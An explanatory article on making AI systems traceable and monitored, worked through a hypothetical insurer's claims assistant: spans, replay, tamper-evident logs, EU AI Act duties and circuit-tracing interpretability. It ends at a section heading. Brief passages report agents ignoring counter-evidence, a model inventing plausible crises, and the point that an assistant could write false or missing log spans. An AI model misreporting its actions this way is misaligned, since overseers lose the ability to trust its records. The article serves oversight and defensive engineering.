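# Traceable AI systems and continuous monitoring for early signs of failure

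## What it means to trace and monitor an AI system

An AI system is traceable when someone can follow one of its outputs back through the data, software steps and computations that produced it. Continuous monitoring means watching the system while it runs, so that its operators can find small faults and act before they do serious harm. Both ideas are older than AI. Investigators in commercial aviation examine minor incidents as well as crashes, and engineers who build flight controls or railway signalling have standard terms for faults and failures. AI adds a new kind of component to such systems, the neural network. Developers train it on examples instead of programming it rule by rule, so nobody has written down how it reaches its results.

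Tracing and monitoring matter more now that language models, neural networks trained to produce text, work as agents. An agent chooses actions, calls other software and continues from the results, often for many steps without a person watching. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe the oversight of advanced AI as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Tracing helps most directly with investigating incidents, though monitoring uses the same records.

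### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to handle 10,000 claims a day. For each claim, the assistant reads the customer's form, looks up the policy clauses that apply, and passes both to a language model. If the model approves the claim, the assistant orders the payment through a tool, which is software that the model can call.

In March the insurer raises the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) for water damage from €250 to €500 on all its policies. Staff add the new clause to the database but forget to delete the old one. This does no harm for weeks, because the lookup ranks the new clause first. Then a routine overnight rebuild of the search index reverses the ranking, and in the morning the lookup starts to return the old clause.

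The language model reads and applies that clause correctly. The insurer now overpays by €250 on each of the 200 or so water-damage claims that the model approves in a day. The overpayments total about €50,000 a day, but average only €5 a claim across all 10,000 claims. No error message appears, and overpaid customers seldom complain. If nobody notices for thirty days, the insurer will have overpaid about 6,000 claims by a total of about €1.5 million.

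### Faults, failures and precursors

The standard definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors are never visible outside the system. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. It is active when it causes an error and dormant when it does not.

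The insurer's leftover clause is a fault, dormant from March until the night of the rebuild. The error is the outdated text in the model's input, and the failure is the overpayment. Sometimes the error causes no failure, as when the lookup returns the old clause for a claim that the model then rejects on other grounds. This is a precursor, a small observable event that tends to come before a serious failure. It exposes the same defect without an overpayment, but only if somebody is monitoring the system.

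Usage of "error" and "fault" varies, which can confuse anyone who compares incident reports. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the form that mistake takes in the software. By these definitions, the forgetting was the error and came first.

A dormant fault can disrupt much more than one insurer's payments. In November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, suffered a major outage. According to the chief executive's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to database permissions caused a database to write multiple entries into a file that the company's bot-detection software reads. The file doubled in size and was sent to every machine in the network. The software crashed because the file now exceeded its size limit, which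 had been harmless while the file stayed small. Checking the file's size before distributing it would probably have prevented the outage.

Other failures develop slowly and go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 of them in a personal-assistant agent that had run continuously since March 2026. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing through most of them. In some cases the language model turned an error into plausible text, including an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu finds that nearly every incident had a trigger that set it off, an amplifier that spread it, and a concealer that hid it from people. For the insurer, the trigger is the index rebuild. The amplifier is a lookup that feeds every claim without checking which version of a clause is in force, and the concealer is software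 that records success whenever it finds any clause. Wu advises fixing amplifiers and concealers, because new triggers will always appear. The evidence comes from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

### Transparency as a principle of safe design

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists transparency among eight principles of safe design, including redundancy and fail-safes. Transparency here means that the people operating a system know enough about it to interact with it safely. A pilot, for example, has to know how the autopilot works, how to switch it on and how to override it. The textbook's web page, *Safe Design Principles*, adds the example of cabin crew who know a code that opens the cockpit door if the pilot stops answering. They do not need to know how to fly the plane,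 since how much transparency is enough depends on what a person may have to do.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes this more precise by applying to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents as products of whole systems. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting on the process, a way to determine its state (the observability condition), and a model of how it behaves. A claims supervisor who sees only decisions and amounts does not meet the observability condition. She can stop payments and knows what a correct payment looks like, but her screen doesn't show the version of the clause. Adding it would take little effort and require no insight into the language model.

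Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Hendrycks illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in 1999. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could turn off the thrusters. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a landing, and the software cut the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. Every component did what its designers intended, as did the insurer's database, model and payment tool. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, concludes that builders should treat every learned model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system to survive its mistakes. The chapter uses Leveson's example of a gas tank, where a relief valve does more for safety than thicker walls, which make a burst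 less likely but the explosion worse because the pressure is higher.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay published around 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, uses transparency in a different sense, to mean that a system's design is open to inspection. The essay describes a view common at the time, that testing a closed system gives some confidence, while a system people can inspect allows further kinds of verification, including mathematical proof in some cases. But the most useful AI methods were among the least transparent. The essay also questions parts of this view. A system of 200 logical rules may be readable, but one with 100,000 may not be, and some of a system's transparency may come from the interface people use to examine it. These doubts have held up better than the hope of building on transparent methods,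 since today's language models are neural networks. The point about interfaces applies directly to the insurer, because its 10,000 records a day are transparent only in principle if nobody can search them.

### The pathway through the system and the pathway through the model

An input-to-output pathway is the sequence of data, software steps and model computations that leads from a request to a result. Most of the insurer's pathway is ordinary: a form, a database, a search index, the program that assembles the model's input, a payment tool, and the staff who maintain the clauses. These parts and the call to the language model make up the system pathway. The model pathway is the sequence of computations inside that call.

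A language model first turns text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which training has fixed, and applies a simple function to the result. In its simplest form, layer $l$ computes

$$h_{l+1} = f(W_l h_l + b_l),$$

where $h_l$ holds the activations, the numbers that this particular input produces, and $W_l$ and $b_l$ hold the weights. Whoever runs the model can save all of it. (An insurer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot, though the provider can.) Suppose the model has 32 layers and passes 4,096 activations from each layer to the next for every word or word fragment it reads. A claim of 2,000 fragments then produces about 262 million numbers, all of them exact and repeatable.

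The engineer has no key to what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes on examples, without tying each number to one meaning. Hendrycks shows a randomly chosen neuron in an image model that often seems to respond to text about travel, though he finds it hard to be sure, and many neurons have no single clear interpretation. Methods much simpler than deep networks can also be opaque. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, can break photographs of faces into building-block images, most of which match no facial feature that a person could name. The €250 deductible is somewhere in the 262 million numbers, probably spread over a great many of them. Researchers can recover some of this content.

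An investigator can explain the error from the outdated clause without examining the model's activations. A record of the system pathway shows that the model received the wrong text, while even a perfect reading of the activations would show only that the model applied that text correctly. If the lookup returns the right clause and the model still applies a deductible of €250, the record shows correct inputs and a wrong output, so the cause must be inside the model. Checking the system pathway first is easier, and it shows whether the model's internals are worth examining.

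People tracing a failure can blame an agent when the fault lies in the software around it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of cooperating agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers, who were asked to name the responsible agent, had blamed one of the other agents in 21 of the 25. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) also catalogues many defects outside the model, including 48 faults at the interface between agent software and model provider, 67 in how agents take in and keep information, and a project with the wrong file paths in its configuration.

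### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant on 1,000 claims before release and finds no mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a rule for this situation: after $n$ hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is about even. The rule carries over to claims. If every failure rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, and $n$ claims have passed, the chance that $m$ more will pass is

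$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

This is one half when $n = m = 1{,}000$ and about 9% for the first full day of 10,000 claims. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a well-built system, but anyone who wants a more optimistic one needs a reason other than the test results.

Regulators expect aircraft to have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. So engineers also study the design until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, with that confidence, $n$ hours without failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more hours without failure. They think this method can't be used for learned components, because nobody understands those components in enough detail. Instead, they propose surrounding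 them with simpler, well-understood guards that check behaviour at runtime. Other researchers try to establish confidence in the model itself through careful training and analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit.

This arithmetic also assumes that the future will resemble the past. The insurer's index changed after release, so the tests had examined an earlier version of the system. People can also build their own mistakes into the tests they write. In one of Wu's incidents, a function searched three places for a file that the deployment process had put in a fourth, so it fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. The tests passed throughout because their author had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption. The log recorded the fallback, but nobody read the entry.

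### How traces and monitoring depend on each other

A trace is the linked record of every step the system took on one request. Monitoring compares many requests with a baseline, which is the system's measured normal behaviour. Suppose an insurer's average water-damage payment rises from €5,000 to €5,250. Monitoring detects the rise, but the cause could be a storm, higher repair costs, fraud or a fault. The trace of any one overpaid claim contains the cause, but nobody has a reason to open that trace among 10,000 others, and anyone who did would see an orderly decision based on a genuine clause. Comparing twenty traces from before the rise with twenty from after it shows that the clause version changed overnight.

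Monitoring can only check what the traces record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are running checks on modest claims that support a critical one. The critical claim might be that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, and the modest one that it keeps at least a metre away from them. Recording each time a car comes closer than that gives warning before anyone is hurt. Many breaches by one car suggest a dirty sensor, while many across the fleet suggest a design flaw. The insurer could similarly check that every clause the lookup returns is the version in force. This check would raise an alert on the first water-damage claim of the morning, but only if the trace includes the version.

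Such checks have to continue for as long as the system runs. In Dobbe's account, Leveson's sixth lesson is that systems tend to drift toward higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that leading indicators can detect this drift. Someone also has to act on those indicators. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs in detail, and in 68 of them the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of the 68, no agent ever mentioned that evidence, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. An AI model annotated the runs without a human agreement check, so the counts may shift. In Wu's experience, a person reading the agent's ordinary output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week only for that reading.

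## Recording each step from input to output

An insurer can trace an overpaid claim back to the outdated clause only if its software recorded enough at the time. Few published designs show how to do this for a whole system. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found none that covered an entire production system, which makes it hard to follow a fault from end to end. A team usually has to join records from several tools, and this step needs the most care.

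### Building a trace

When a claim arrives, the software gives it a trace identifier, a random number that no other request shares. Each step then writes a record called a span, which holds the trace identifier, the span's own identifier, the identifier of its parent (the step that called it), the start and end times, and any error. An engineer can use these links to rebuild the order of events even if the steps ran on different machines and their records arrived out of order. Every step has to pass on the trace identifier. If a program takes claims from a queue without copying the identifier, it starts a new trace and splits the claim's history in two.

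OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the contents of spans so that different tools can read them. Its older conventions covered web requests and database queries but not agent invocations, as the database company Greptime (2026) points out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds model calls, document retrieval and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds agents. For the insurer, a claim might produce eight spans, with the first as the parent of the other seven.

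| Span | OpenTelemetry operation | What the insurer stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle claim | `invoke_agent` | Claim number, agent name and version |
| Read form | None | The form and the amounts taken from it |
| Find clauses | `retrieval` | Query, clause identifiers, scores and versions, build number of the search index |
| Assemble input | None | Template version, software version |
| Decide claim | `chat` | Instructions, input, output, model requested, model that answered, settings |
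| Approve payment | None | Name of the claims handler, time, decision, what the screen displayed |
| Pay | `execute_tool` | Arguments, result, payment reference |
| Notify customer | `execute_tool` | Text of the letter, delivery result |

The conventions have no operation for human approval, so the insurer has to define its own span for that step. An organisation chart can't replace the span. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says evidence of human oversight consists of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened.

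The record needs two fields for the model's name, because the model that answers may differ from the one the software requested. In OpenTelemetry's example, a request goes to `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`. A provider can point the short name at a newer model without the customer changing anything. The recorded provider name is less reliable, because several companies offer their models through the same interface as OpenAI and the recording software may identify the wrong one.

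If the insurer trains or adapts a model itself, it should also record how each version was produced. *Record-Keeping*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model. An auditor can then trace a payment to the model version and then to the data used to train it.

These formats are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had no official release as of 21 August. A team that adopts them should record which version each trace follows, or a renamed field will look like missing data.

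Many monitoring tools save money by keeping only a sample of traces. At a rate of 1%, the insurer would keep traces for about two of its 200 overpaid claims a day. That would be enough to notice the pattern eventually, but it wouldn't help most customers who ask about their own claim. A harmful action that occurs once a day would take 100 days on average to appear in the sample. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends that software which uploads content to separate storage do so whether or not the span is sampled.

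### From a wrong payment back to the clause

Suppose an auditor checks a bank transfer of €5,250 by working backwards from it. The customer's repair bill was €5,500 and the deductible is now €500, so the insurer should have paid €5,000. The insurer requires a claims handler to approve any payment above €5,000.

1. She searches for the bank's payment reference and finds the payment span, which contains the trace identifier.
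2. The tool's arguments contain the amount €5,250, and so does the model's output. The tool paid what the model ordered.
3. The approval span contains the name of a claims handler. His screen displayed the decision and the amount, but no clause.
4. The model's output subtracts €250 from €5,500, and its input contains a clause with a deductible of €250. The model applied the text it received.
5. The retrieval span lists version 1 of the clause above version 2. A similar claim from the previous day has them in the opposite order, under an earlier build number for the search index.

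The auditor now has the clause, the night on which the ranking changed and the likely cause. The fifth step depends on a version field, which is not part of the standard format's recommended minimum. For each retrieved document, OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score. If both versions of the clause share an identifier, the retrieval spans from before and after the rebuild differ only in their scores. The auditor would know from the model's input that the assistant used a €250 deductible, but she couldn't trace that figure to its database entry. The insurer can add a version field, since the convention sets only a minimum.

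With the default settings, she would get stuck sooner. Software that follows the conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs, outputs, retrieved documents or tool arguments unless a developer turns this on. She would see a successful retrieval and a successful model call, the duration of each, and the number of word fragments the model read and wrote. She couldn't tell from the trace whether the system had retrieved the wrong clause or made a mistake in the calculation. Naveed and colleagues write that in any system that retrieves documents and then generates text, people have to assess the two steps separately to know which one produced a poor answer.

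Once she knows the cause, she can use the version field again to find every affected claim, by searching for water-damage payments made since the rebuild that were based on version 1. Without the field, staff would have to search the stored text of thousands of model inputs, if the insurer had kept it.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

An auditor may want to run the claim again and watch the mistake happen. The result can differ even with an identical input. A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a score $z_i$, and the software usually picks a fragment at random with probability

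$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how often it picks lower-scoring fragments. Suppose a reply has 20 fragments and a second run has a 95% chance of repeating each choice. The whole reply then repeats with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest score. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, though OpenTelemetry describes an identical result as only "more likely" with the same seed.

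Rounding causes smaller differences. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each step rounds down, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A model's activations therefore repeat exactly only if the hardware performs the same operations in the same order. When two fragments have almost equal scores, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. The insurer cannot record the batch, which depends on other customers' traffic.

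By the time of the replay, staff may also have corrected the index, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, explains that runs with the same start can differ because inference is random, plans depend on events, and the available tools can change. It recommends that testers define how much variation is acceptable, because exact repetition is too strict a test.

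A replay is more informative when run as an experiment. The auditor runs the stored input 50 times with the old clause and 50 times with the new one, using recorded tool results because a replay connected to the real payment tool would pay the customer again. If every run subtracts €250 with the old clause and €500 with the new one, the clause caused the overpayment, even if the wording varies between runs. Rare mistakes need more runs, and an auditor who fails to reproduce one in a handful of runs has learned very little. If the model makes a mistake on 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 64% for 50 runs and 95% for about 150.

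To keep these options open, the insurer should store the exact text it sent to the model, the settings and any seed, the identity of the model that responded, the result of every tool call and the output. If it runs the model on its own machines, it should also record the version of the serving software, the type of processor and a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. Even after the model is no longer available, an auditor can read the clause in the stored input and check the subtraction by hand.

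### Storing traces and reading them

If an average span takes 20 kilobytes, eight spans for each of 10,000 claims come to

$$8 \times 20\ \text{KB} \times 10{,}000 = 1.6\ \text{GB}$$

a day, or about 290 GB in six months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a plausible price for plain cloud storage, that costs about €6 a month. Services that index the data for fast searching charge more.

Reading traces costs far more than storing them. An auditor who earns €40 an hour and needs ten minutes per trace costs nearly €7 a trace, about as much as storing all 1.8 million traces for a month. Reading a full day's traces would take 1,667 hours and cost about €67,000, more than the €50,000 that the insurer loses each day to the outdated clause. It therefore makes sense to store every trace and choose carefully which ones to read.

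Long agent runs can exceed this estimate because an agent often sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 4 KB, the model receives 4 KB at the first step and 200 KB at the last. The stored inputs total 5.1 MB, although they contain only 200 KB of unique text. Storing each message once, under its hash, and listing the hashes in the spans removes nearly all this repetition.

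Saving the model's activations would take much more storage. A single claim produces 262 million numbers, which fill 524 MB at two bytes each, and a day's claims fill 5.2 TB. An insurer that has the weights and the exact input can instead recompute the activations, with small rounding differences, for the few claims that matter.

### Privacy, access and alteration

A claim contains a customer's address and bank details, and often an account of what went wrong in their home. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, which is one reason it leaves them out by default. It says storing them in the span works best in settings such as testing before release. For production systems where data is sensitive or bulky, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. The insurer's engineers could then see timings, versions and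 errors for every claim, while only a small group of investigators could open the text. The system should also record each time someone opens the text.

Masking names and account numbers before storage reduces the harm from a leak, but the stored input then differs from what the model received, so a replay may behave differently. For water-damage claims, masking is probably a good trade, since the customer's name should have no effect on the deductible. Investigating whether the model treats customers differently by name would require the original text, kept under stricter access.

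The record is also evidence, and somebody may have a reason to change it. The assistant's own account should be able to add spans but never edit or delete them, and neither should the staff whose work the spans document. Hashes make alteration visible. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record and $H$ is the hash function, the log stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i),$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one old record changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator with full control could recompute the whole chain, so the insurer should send the latest hash each day to an outside party, such as its auditor. Anyone can then compare the chain with the copy. This protects a record only after the software has written it. If the assistant writes a false span, or none at all, the chain will still look correct. Comparing the log with the bank's own list of payments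 can expose missing spans.

Removing a record would break the chain, so the insurer keeps text containing personal data outside it. The chain includes only a hash of the text, computed together with a random number. When the retention period ends, the insurer deletes the text and the random number. The chain remains intact, and nobody can recover the text by hashing likely guesses.

### Who holds which part of the record

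So far the insurer has controlled most of the pathway, but in practice it may buy the assistant from a software company that rents the language model from a provider. The provider then holds the weights, the activations, and the logs of its own content filters. The software company holds the instructions, the program that assembles the input, and its release history. The insurer, which EU law calls the deployer, holds the clauses, the approvals, and the payments.

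In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access for auditors. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. They also asked 128 practitioners to assess 43 audit requirements drawn from the literature, and added one on external components and supply chains based on the responses.

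The insurer can prepare for this in its contracts. Each model response carries an identifier from the provider, and storing it in the trace lets the provider find its record of that call. The identifier is little help if the provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the insurer first asks on day 40. The contracts should state how long each company keeps its records, how quickly it must hand them over during an investigation, and how much notice it gives before changing a model. Without the provider's records, investigators may blame the wrong component, as happened with the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found.

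### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For the claims assistant, that would be the software company, even though it rents its model from someone else.

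Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so an insurer could comply fully and still lack the provider's logs. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. Financial institutions meet that duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

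None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Data protection law applies throughout.

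The insurer's assistant is probably outside these duties, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance and does not mention water damage claims. The insurer still has good reason to go beyond the legal minimum. Its leftover clause dates from March, and if the index had been rebuilt in November, a six-month log would no longer contain the change that created the fault. Version histories are small and contain little personal data, so the insurer can keep them for as long as the system runs and delete customers' text much earlier.

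The Act also leaves most of the logs' content unspecified. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These are the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For everything else, Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. Regulators may read Article 12 less strictly, but the claims handler's approval of €5,250 without seeing the clause was such a failure, and only the approval span shows it.

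### An acceptance test

According to IAPP, many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can check both by having someone who did not build the system draw 20 outputs at random and try to reconstruct each from the record alone. For each claim, the tester has to establish what the customer submitted, which clause version and model the assistant used, what the model received and produced, who approved the payment, and why it was that amount.

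The tester should draw the 20 cases from the insurer's decisions and the bank's payments, not from the trace store, because a sample of existing traces cannot include a missing one. Only about 2% of claims are approved water-damage claims, so a random draw has a 67% chance of containing none. Adding a few cases from each important group, such as large payments and claims that ended in an error, ensures that each group is represented. The original 20 take a little over three hours at ten minutes each.

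Twenty successes are modest evidence, because if the record were inadequate for 10% of outputs, all 20 would still pass about 12% of the time. After 20 successes, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the share of outputs with inadequate records is below 14%. Getting that down to 1% would take about 300 successes with no failures. An automatic check that every trace contains every required field can cover all 10,000 claims a day, but the tester still has to judge whether the fields explain the result. If any reconstruction fails, the insurer should add the missing field and draw a new sample. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the index or a supplier.

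## Tracing what happens inside the model

Suppose the insurer's auditor reviews another wrong payment and finds nothing wrong with the record. A pipe burst in a customer's bathroom, and part of the ceiling fell and broke a glass shower screen. The lookup returned the right clauses: a €500 deductible for water damage, a €250 deductible for broken glass, and a rule that the original cause of the damage decides which one applies. The cause was water, but the model subtracted €250, so the mistake happened inside the model.

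Different methods for investigating a model's mistake let an auditor make different claims. Removing part of the input can show that this part affected the output. An attribution graph, once tested, can support a claim about the steps between input and output. A probe provides weaker evidence, showing that a property is detectable in the activations. A search of the training data shows only that it contains a similar text.

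### Removing part of the input

Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The simplest way is to delete one part, run the model again and compare the probability of the same output $y$. The score of part $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x$ is the full input and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that part. The auditor gives the model its own decision up to the point where the deductible appears, and reads off the probability of "250" as the next fragment. (If the provider doesn't return probabilities, she can run each version 50 times and count.) She might get these results:

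| Part removed | Probability of "250" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | |
| Glass clause | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| Description of the shower screen | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Rule on the cause of damage | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Water-damage clause | 0.97 | −0.19 |

She can now say that the glass clause led to the €250 deductible on this claim. The model made almost no use of the rule that should have determined the deductible. To test this further, she can change the amount in the glass clause to €300. If the model then subtracts €300, it is taking the number from that clause.

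Deletion can mislead when two parts contain the same information. If an old letter in the file also mentions €250, the model can still find the number after she deletes either source, so both may score close to zero. Testing every combination of 20 parts would take about a million runs, so she has to choose which pairs to delete together. Deletion can also leave an odd text, such as a form that refers to a missing clause, so it is safer to replace the clause with a harmless one of similar length.

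The scores don't explain why the model preferred the glass clause. It may have treated the whole claim as glass damage, picked the lower deductible, or used the last amount it read. She can test the last explanation by reversing the order of the clauses. The other two are harder to separate by editing inputs alone, and the activations may help with that.

### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replace part of the model with units that are easier to read. These researchers at the AI company Anthropic train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each text fragment separately. The units of the transcoder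 are called features. At layer $\ell$ their activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ holds the model's activations at that layer and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Features from this layer and all earlier ones together reconstruct the output of the MLP:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

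Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average fragment. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

In an 18-layer research model, the version with features predicted the same next fragment as the original on only half the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each position takes information from. With these corrections, the outputs match exactly on that prompt, although the two versions may still compute them differently.

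Next comes the contribution of each feature to each later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of $s$ times the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. On the bathroom claim, a feature that promotes the output "250" might receive $6 \times 0.5 = 3.0$ from a "glass damage" feature and $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ from a "deductible" feature. A "water damage" feature might contribute $4 \times (-0.2) = -0.8$, and an error node 1.0. The total is 4.0, a quarter of which has no explanation.

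Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs, convert each node's inputs to shares of their total, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. The glass feature supplies 3.0 of the 5.6 total input to the "250" feature, or 54%. If the "250" feature supplies 60% of the output's input, the glass feature's influence along this path is $0.54 \times 0.60$, or about 32%. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group features that play the same role, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

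### Testing the graph

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether the predicted effect follows. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another that was more direct. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

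The auditor could suppress the "glass damage" features in the same way and predict that the model will switch to €500. If it still subtracts €250, the graph is wrong or missing an important path. She should write down the prediction before the test, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Their technique holds part of the network at the changed values, which guarantees some of the predicted internal effects, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

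More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means a perfect match in order. When they made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged increasingly after that, so short chains of explanation are more trustworthy than long ones.

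Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%, and the error can be far larger on unusual text. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled part were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

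The method's failure to explain attention is a more serious gap for the auditor. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from beside the correct answer. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. For the bathroom claim, a graph may likewise show that the model copied €250 from the glass clause, which the auditor already knows, but not why it attended to that clause. The graph may also miss the role of the rule on causes, because by default it shows only active features, and the decisive fact may be that a feature stayed inactive. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, addresses the attention problem with a method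 that identifies the signals that make the model attend to a particular fragment. This method needs only one run and no replacement model.

### Newer ways to read activations

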